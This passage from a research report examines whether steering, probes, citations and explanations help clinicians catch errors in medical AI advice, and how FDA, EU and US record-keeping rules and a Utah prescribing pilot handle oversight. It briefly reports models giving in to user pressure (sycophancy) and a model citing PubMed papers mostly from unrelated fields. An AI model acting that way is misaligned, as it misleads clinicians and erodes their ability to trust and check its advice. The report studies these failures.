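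A fair test of steering also needs a comparison with a simpler method. On Liu's held-out questions, taking the majority vote of ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, more than any steering result on MedQA described here. In the triage-format study, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% in a single run when instructed to think like a frontline clinician, compared with 74.2% to 86.7% in the four formats without that instruction.

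### Using the signal as an alarm

A probe that can't repair an answer may still help a nurse choose which answers to check, as Basu and colleagues suggest. Suppose 60 of 1,000 messages describe hazards, the same 6% as in their real messages, and the model misses 30 of them. If a probe used as an alarm catches 90% of hazards and wrongly flags 5% of benign messages, it flags 54 hazards and 47 benign messages. If it works equally well on the hazards the model missed, it catches 27 of those 30, whereas a repair that corrects 24% of them would fix about 7. The nurse has to read 101 messages, but the alarm doesn't change any correct answers.

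A clinic would have to test such an alarm on real messages alone, because the 98.2% score came from a mixture of real and written cases. The clinic should also try an ordinary text classifier trained on the same labels. If that works just as well, the clinic doesn't need access to the model's internals.

Detecting a dangerous message is also easier than detecting a wrong answer. Liu's probe for wrong answers ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one only 61% of the time on new questions. The probe beat five other measures of uncertainty, but it would still miss many errors or flag many correct answers.

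Developers can combine the two uses by steering the model when an alarm goes off. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes such a system for two small models, designed partly to keep them from giving in to pressure from users. The researchers also gave the models 100 wrong earlier answers about patient records and asked them to check again. They warn that stronger or more persistent steering can sometimes make a model less likely to correct itself, which would be dangerous when a doctor rightly challenges its answer.

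## Whether sources and reasons help clinicians catch errors

Even an accurate trace helps a doctor only if she accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice more often with it than without it. Many studies instead measure how much clinicians trust or prefer an answer, which is easier. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), for example, 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with a chatbot that showed them the guideline passages behind its answers. They rated the second chatbot's sources higher for verifiability (84% versus 35%) and consistently preferred it. They also rated its recommendations as correct more often, so the extra trust may have been deserved. But the ratings don't show whether the passages helped anyone notice a mistake.

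### Trust can rise while error detection falls

Suppose doctors ask a model about 100 anticoagulant doses, and it gets 80 right and 20 wrong. The numbers below are constructed.

| Model's advice | Accepted without a trace | Rejected without a trace | Accepted with a trace | Rejected with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (80) | 56 | 24 | 72 | 8 |
| Wrong (20) | 10 | 10 | 14 | 6 |

With the trace, the doctors accept 86 answers instead of 66, so trust has gone up. Good decisions (right advice accepted plus wrong advice rejected) also go up, from 66 to 78. But the doctors now catch only 6 of the 20 errors instead of 10. The trace makes all advice more persuasive, and good decisions increase only because most of the advice is right. If accepting a wrong dose does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, this trace does more harm than good.

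### Explanations from image models

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, is older than language models. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases ended in unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. Experience helps only partly. In a mammography study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists saw ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten ratings correct to establish the system's credibility. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

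Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors. They recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the model's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Each clinician reviewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

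Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

Explanations may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a map of the pixels that most affected the prediction. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant.

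A highlighted region shows which part of the input a model was sensitive to, but it doesn't give a doctor a claim to look up. Language models can offer reasons and sources that a doctor can at least try to check, so we can't tell from these results whether such reasons and sources help doctors catch errors.

### Wrong advice from a language model

Training doctors to be skeptical of AI does not ensure that they catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants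 consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The flawed advice contained errors in three of the six cases. If the scores average all six cases and the errors lowered scores only on those three, the loss on those three was about 28 points.

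A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light color from green to red. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

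The traffic light only shows doctors which answers to doubt, which may be what they most need. It gives no reasons and cites no source. The trial tested it together with the benchmark figure, so the figure may account for some of the benefit. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which is probably far more than in practice. If errors were rarer, a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms, and doctors might learn to ignore them.

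### Displayed reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, which all diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group worked without a model. The other three saw GPT-4's output as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five ranked diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was correct.

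| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Doctors' accuracy compared with no model | Doctors gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | Doctors gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw its step-by-step reasoning, and no more often when they saw only its diagnosis (last column). This comparison doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The reasoning appears to help only when compared with the ranked list, which seems to have made doctors worse at rejecting errors. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five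 options looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth.

Some of the 7.2-point advantage over the bare diagnosis probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 got one more case right when it wrote out its reasoning. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right. But the advantage (94.0% versus 89.6%) was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. That filter also removed many of the cases in which advice could make a difference. The radiologists gave no diagnosis before they saw the advice, so some who agreed with a wrong answer may have made the same mistake on their own.

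### Citations that seem to support the answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring the effect of citations. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw an answer from CORA, a retrieval system that used the open model Llama-4 Scout, and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they believed the answer, and could then change their own.

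Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The next table covers the decisions in which only the physician or only CORA was right at the start.

| | Physician judged that a citation supported CORA | Physician saw no supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
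| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they saw apparent support for CORA's answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw none. They were also worse at telling good advice from bad when they saw support. They moved to CORA's answer 77% of the time when it was right and abandoned their own 65% of the time when CORA was wrong, a difference of 12 points, compared with 26 points without apparent support.

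The physicians had reason to rely on this signal. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters saw a supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the others. Deferring more would have raised the physicians' scores. Of the 144 decisions in the table with apparent support, CORA was right in 121, and the physicians' final answers were right in 101. In a study that reports only accuracy, doctors who stopped checking answers with good-looking citations would therefore appear to do better, even though they would catch none of CORA's errors in those answers.

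The evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. CORA was wrong and the physician was right in only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its citations more generously. No group saw answers without citations, so the study can't show whether removing the citations would have helped. The study also excluded questions for which CORA classified its evidence as insufficient, more than half of the original set.

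An outdated guideline can fully support a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have done so and that the apparent support was therefore an illusion, but this is not always true.

Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-experts trusted a model's answers more when the answers included citations, even if the researchers had picked those citations at random.

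### Whether doctors check

A citation can reveal an error only if someone reads the cited passage. Chanda and colleagues required physicians to rate every passage, so their results cover only doctors who read the passages. There seems to be no published figure for how often doctors open citations in ordinary use. Companies that sell these tools could count how often doctors click on citations, and a hospital could ask for those counts before buying a tool.

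Three papers give reasons to expect a low rate. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to automated advice more when it is harder to verify. In *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (Du, Paluch and colleagues, 2024), a doctor reported that checking GPT-4's responses took more effort than diagnosing without it. That is one person's experience with an old model, but clinicians are unlikely to check a tool's answers if checking takes more effort than working without the tool. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* argues that some clinicians need substantial time to understand a model's explanations.

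A quick check of a citation can also mislead. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes telling Claude Opus 4.6 to cite a PubMed number for every clinical claim. The model produced 577 different numbers, of which 78.9% belonged to papers in unrelated fields and 15.3% to clinically relevant ones. A doctor who confirms that such a paper exists may feel reassured without noticing that it is about another disease.

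### Errors that no citation can reveal

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured how much harm models' advice could do if a doctor followed it exactly. They built 100 cases from real electronic consultations, in which doctors had asked Stanford specialists for advice. Panels of three physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. An error counted as severe if all three physicians on a panel agreed that taking a harmful action, or leaving out a needed one, could severely harm the patient.

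Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources, the advice contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates, which fits Feng and colleagues' ranking better than the NYU study's. But the scoring ignored citations, so we can't tell whether citations contributed to the tools' safety.

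More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. This limits how much citations can help, because they only let a doctor check what the answer says. If the model recommends 2.5 mg of apixaban for the 84-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and cites the right paragraph, but never mentions that her kidneys need continued monitoring, every claim in the answer has support and the omission is still dangerous. The 80% figure may be somewhat too high, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Even so, a list of what the relevant guideline requires might help doctors catch more of these errors than a citation after each sentence.

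The same study included a randomized trial with 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. But physicians who used GPT-5.4 often left out appropriate recommendations it had given, and they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case. Their plans combined with all of its recommendations would have scored higher than either the plans or the recommendations alone.

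Doctors in this trial did much worse than they could have because they ignored good advice, whereas the physicians in Pakistan did worse because they followed bad advice. A trace that makes all advice more persuasive would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

### Validation or explanation

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current methods of explaining single decisions offer clinicians false hope, and that hospitals should put thorough validation first, in the settings and populations where a model will be used. An explanation might highlight part of an X-ray without showing what about that part mattered, so the doctor assumes that the model used the feature she would have used. The explanation is also an approximation that can be wrong, which gives her a second uncertain output to judge. The review *To explain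 or not to explain?* adds that explanations may make wrong predictions harder to recognize, and that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

In a related argument from 2019, the philosopher Alex John London said that accuracy, shown by careful testing, should matter more for medical AI than an explanation of how it reaches its answers. He compared models with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without a settled account of its mechanism, because they have evidence that the drugs work.

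The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug's molecule stays the same after approval, whereas developers update models and the documents they draw on change, so a validation result can become outdated. Validation also measures only average accuracy. If testing shows that a model picks the right apixaban dose 97% of the time, a doctor still doesn't know whether her patient is among the other 3%. She could find out in under a minute by checking the three dosing criteria on the drug's label.

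The objection from Ghassemi and her coauthors is weakest in cases like that example, because a passage from the label is evidence about the drug, not an explanation of the model. The doctor can use it to check the dose even if the model never used it. The objection is stronger against chains of thought and attribution graphs, which are supposed to describe the model's reasoning.

Developers can also use traces that clinicians can't. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends comparing explanations across many right and wrong predictions to find the causes of common failures and signs of bias. Ahsan and Wallace found one such sign, a feature linking Black patients with incarceration. A doctor with one patient could do little with this finding, but a developer could act on it before release. Ghassemi and her coauthors accept this use of explanations.

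Validation results, like citations, can reassure clinicians without informing them. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024), physicians read details of how a model for treating multiple myeloma had performed in testing. They then rated the model as more reliable, but most could not describe the validation they had just read about, so someone with more time than the treating doctor has to judge the results.

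These systems also haven't been validated enough. Ghassemi told Spichak in 2026 that there is insufficient evidence to claim that any of them improves patients' outcomes. Hospitals can validate a system that provides traces, and they should test the model and its traces together. Testing the model alone would not detect the kind of harm found in Chanda and colleagues' study, which came from how physicians responded to the display.

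### Mechanistic explanations remain untested on clinicians

No published study seems to have measured clinicians' decisions after showing them a mechanistic explanation, such as an attribution graph or a list of active features. The raters in the concept-center study compared finished answers without seeing the model's internals. Fuellen and colleagues argue that clinicians would judge answers better if they understood how language models work, but they tested no clinicians and call their examples hypotheses for future studies. The closest evidence is the discouraging results with the image explanations above, which also come from a model's computation.

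Graphs take too long to read at the bedside. A probe used as an alarm is more promising, and it could control a traffic-light warning like the one tested with ChatGPT-5.1. Doctors would need to know how often the probe's warnings are right, but not how it works.

Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would test whether citations help clinicians catch errors. Researchers would show them right and wrong answers, each with a passage that supports it, contradicts it or only matches its topic, or with no citation. The same design would work for written reasoning or an internal warning. The experiment would need many more errors than their own study had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of wrong answers that doctors reject, a trial would need about 170 independent decisions on wrong answers in each group. It would need more in practice because each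 doctor makes several decisions, which are not independent.

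## What regulators require a clinician to be able to review

US law treats software more leniently if a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations, whether or not clinicians do so in practice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, so developers can sell it without going through the FDA. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is guidance on how the agency interprets the law and which products qualify, but it isn't legally binding. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript from a regulatory consultancy, reproduces its wording.

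### Four criteria

Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single lab result or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgment.
4. It enables her to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

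Software fails the first criterion if it diagnoses the 84-year-old woman's atrial fibrillation from a heart tracing. It can meet the first three if it instead takes the diagnosis from her record and gives her doctor a ranked list of treatments, and the guidance includes a nearly identical example.

A tool that names only apixaban would normally fail the third criterion, because it gives a single specific directive. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. The US label for dabigatran still permits a dose at this woman's level of kidney function, so the safer design would list both drugs and explain why apixaban is preferable.

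A product that fails a criterion can still be sold, but it counts as a device and may need FDA clearance or approval first. The FDA chooses not to enforce those requirements for some low-risk software.

### What the clinician should be able to see

For the fourth criterion, the guidance recommends that developers provide:

- **Intended use:** the product's purpose, its users and the patients it is for.
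- **Inputs:** the information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it matters and how good it must be.
- **Method, data and validation:** a plain-language account of how the software reaches recommendations, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies.
- **Knowns and unknowns:** the relevant facts about this patient, including any missing or unexpected values.

Developers can choose another approach if it also makes independent review possible. The guidance recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first to avoid overload. It gives a guideline labeled with its date or version as an example of a properly identified source.

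Two of the FDA's examples fail only the fourth criterion. One tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. Its labeling covers the intended use, but doctors can't see exactly which inputs it considers, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. The other ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, but doctors can't open the full study reports or see which studies best match their patient. By that standard, a retrieval system that links only to abstracts could also fail.

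### Urgent decisions and patients

The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth criterion because a doctor who has to act at once can't review much. It adds that urgency increases automation bias. For example, the agency would not enforce the device rules for a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from standard measurements, but it would regulate the same tool if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

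The guidance would probably treat the two questions about the woman with atrial fibrillation differently. Her doctor has time to open the apixaban label before choosing a dose. Advice about an antidote while she is bleeding is urgent, and the guidance classifies a similar tool, which recommends an antidote for poisoning with the heart drug digoxin, as a device.

The FDA used to apply the time limit under the third criterion. On January 6, 2026, it moved the limit to the fourth but left some of the old wording in place, which National Law Review suggested might be an oversight. The January 29 version replaced the January 6 one and deleted the leftover reference. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency's overall approach to urgent decisions stayed the same and that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions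 count as time-critical. Even outside emergencies, a doctor with one minute between appointments has no time to read a guideline.

The criterion also depends on what the software is meant to let doctors do, not on what they actually do with it. A product could therefore qualify even if its users miss most of its errors, and doctors in the studies of automation bias often accepted wrong advice. The guidance mentions that some developers may need usability testing, but it sets no minimum share of errors that users should catch.

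The exemption covers only advice to health professionals. Software that shows the apixaban recommendation and the same citation to the patient is a device. The distinction makes sense because patients are less able to judge whether a citation fits. The FDA still doesn't review every health app, since its policy is not to enforce some requirements for certain patient software.

### The file for a kidney-treatment tool

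The FDA's first example of software that meets the fourth criterion lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, in which the kidneys have almost stopped working. The table shows a made-up file for a similar tool, which retrieves passages from kidney guidelines, uses a language model to compare them with a patient's record, and lists treatment options for a specialist. The patient is a 71-year-old man who could have dialysis at a clinic, dialysis at home through the lining of his abdomen (peritoneal dialysis), or an assessment for a transplant.

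| Item | Entry in the file | Can retrieved guidelines fill it? | Can a chain of thought fill it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Options for adults with end-stage kidney disease, for kidney specialists at planned visits; not for emergencies | No | No |
| Inputs | Diagnosis, age, lab results from the last 30 days, past operations and preferences, with the location of each in the record | Partly; they explain why an input matters | No |
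| Method | Software retrieves passages; a language model compares them with the record and drafts the list | Partly; they describe how experts reached the recommendations | No |
| Data | Guideline versions, the studies behind them, and what the developer knows about the model's training data | Partly; they don't cover the model | No |
| Validation | Specialists checked 500 answers about patients from three hospitals that played no part in development; results by age and sex | No | No |
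| Match to this patient | The guideline advises caution with peritoneal dialysis after major abdominal surgery; he had operations in 2014 and 2019 | Yes, for the criteria; the record supplies the facts | Only as a draft to check |
| Unknowns | No recent heart scan; two recorded weights that differ by 9 kg | No | Not reliably |

Retrieved guidelines contribute most to the match, which is also what the specialist can check fastest. Only validation can measure how often the model overlooks an operation in a long record.

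The first five rows describe the product, so a chain of thought, which concerns one answer, can't fill them. It could draft the match, but the file should quote the guideline and the record directly, since a model can leave out the reason that decided its answer. Ordinary software is better for finding the unknowns because it can check whether each expected field is empty.

The data row may be the hardest to complete. A company that rents a general language model may not know what text the model was trained on, so it can't show that the training data represent older patients with kidney disease. It could disclose this in the file and rely on thorough validation, but the guidance doesn't specify whether that would be enough.

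The FDA does not ask for mechanistic evidence in any of its items. The closest item is the list of variables that most influenced a recommendation, which was missing from the mammogram tool. If a rule engine makes the recommendation, its log provides that list. For a language model, the developer could remove the abdominal operations from many test records and measure how often peritoneal dialysis then ranks higher. This requires control of the prompt but no access to the model's internals. Given the FDA's concern about overload, mechanistic tools would be more useful to the developer before release than on the specialist's screen.

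It is less clear whether the "basis" for a recommendation means the evidence that supports it or the evidence the model used to produce it. If the software attaches a matching guideline after the model has answered, the specialist can still use it to judge the advice, which seems to satisfy the purpose of the criterion. But the guidance refers to studies "relied upon", and a source attached afterward doesn't fit that description. A careful developer would test for this reliance by removing the retrieved passages in a set of test cases and reporting how often the recommendations changed.

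### Europe regulates the product either way

The European Union has no matching exemption for software that a doctor can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a device of class IIa or higher. The class rises with the harm that a wrong decision could cause, so the kidney tool would probably be in class IIb or III. An independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine products in all these classes. The manufacturer must provide clinical evidence, along with instructions that explain the product's intended purpose, performance and remaining risks.

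The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. The EU has postponed most of these duties through an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The main requirements for AI in regulated products now apply from August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, instead of August 2027, the previous deadline given by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The law firm Freshfields confirms that these products include medical devices.

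| AI Act article | Main requirement | Application date |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Instructions and a design that let the hospital interpret the output and know the system's limits | August 2, 2028, for medical devices |
| 14, human oversight | A design that lets the people in charge understand the system, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it | August 2, 2028, for medical devices |
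| 86, right to an explanation | A clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements | See below; most medical devices fall outside it |

Article 86 covers only systems on a separate list in the Act's Annex III, and only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The list includes emergency patient triage but not treatment advice in general. The man with kidney disease would therefore probably have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of the kidney tool's role, but an emergency patient whom an AI system ranked as low priority might.

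The right in Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026, but it probably has little practical effect until December 2, 2027, when the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start to apply. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the Act's general application date did not change. The EU postponed the main sections of one chapter, but Article 86 is outside that chapter.

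The duties for medical devices could also shrink before they apply. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a mechanism for limiting AI Act requirements that overlap with product-specific laws. As they stand, neither Article 13 nor Article 14 specifically requires mechanistic evidence. A manufacturer could try to meet them with clear instructions, test results and a usable way to override the system.

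### US health records lose their model labels

Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software in the US have had to give hospitals and other users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its validation and its known risks. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) describes a plain-language format that users could open from the software.

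That requirement is about to end. The government's health-technology office (ONC) removed it, along with a duty to manage the tools' risks, in its HTI-5 final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on October 28, 2026. Most of the rule takes effect on December 27, and the rest on January 1, 2027. The office had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. It removed only 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still dropped the AI labels.

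Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office justified the change partly by a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when proposing it. That doubt is reasonable for labels read at the bedside, since most physicians in Hussain's study couldn't describe validation results they had just read. It applies less to hospital staff who compare products before buying one, because they have more time and need this information.

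The FDA's recommendations for the fourth criterion include much of the same information, so developers who want the exemption still have a reason to provide it. But nobody has to check their files before sale. After the rule takes effect, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes can require them in its contract.

### Prescriptions with no clinician in the loop

Utah is testing a different kind of oversight, in which physicians eventually stop reviewing most prescriptions. In a pilot that began in October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. It uses a questionnaire and a face scan to choose only from preapproved treatments. It offers only drugs applied to the skin and doesn't treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions'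 in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the pilot's three stages.

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

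ASCO AI in Oncology gives different intervals, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

Automation bias could make the 95% agreement target easier to reach if physicians see the AI's prescription before they form their own view. Asking them to choose a treatment first would be a fairer test. The first stage is also small, so even with no serious adverse events among 100 patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

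Sampling is better at detecting common errors than rare ones. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are dangerous. The chance that a 10% sample includes at least one of the five is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Reviewing every reported side effect should catch more of these errors, but only after the patient has used the drug. This may be acceptable for mild acne, where most mistakes are reversible. It would be much harder to defend for anticoagulants, because the first sign of a wrong dose could be a stroke or a serious bleed.

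Utah has waived some of its own rules for 12 months but has not endorsed the product. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the system. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a licensed physician remains the prescriber of record, even for prescriptions that no physician saw in advance.

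Federal law still applies under the agreement. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA permission. The system doesn't appear to qualify for the exemption for decision-support software, because it analyzes skin images and serves patients directly.

Utah's medical licensing board urged state officials to end an earlier, related pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. The state decided to continue the pilot.

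A physician who reviews an acne case a month later needs the original photos, the patient's answers, the treatment rule and the software version. Preapproved treatments simplify part of this review, because she can compare the prescription with the rule for mild acne. But if the system misclassified severe acne as mild, the prescription would still match the rule, and she could catch the error only by looking at the photos.
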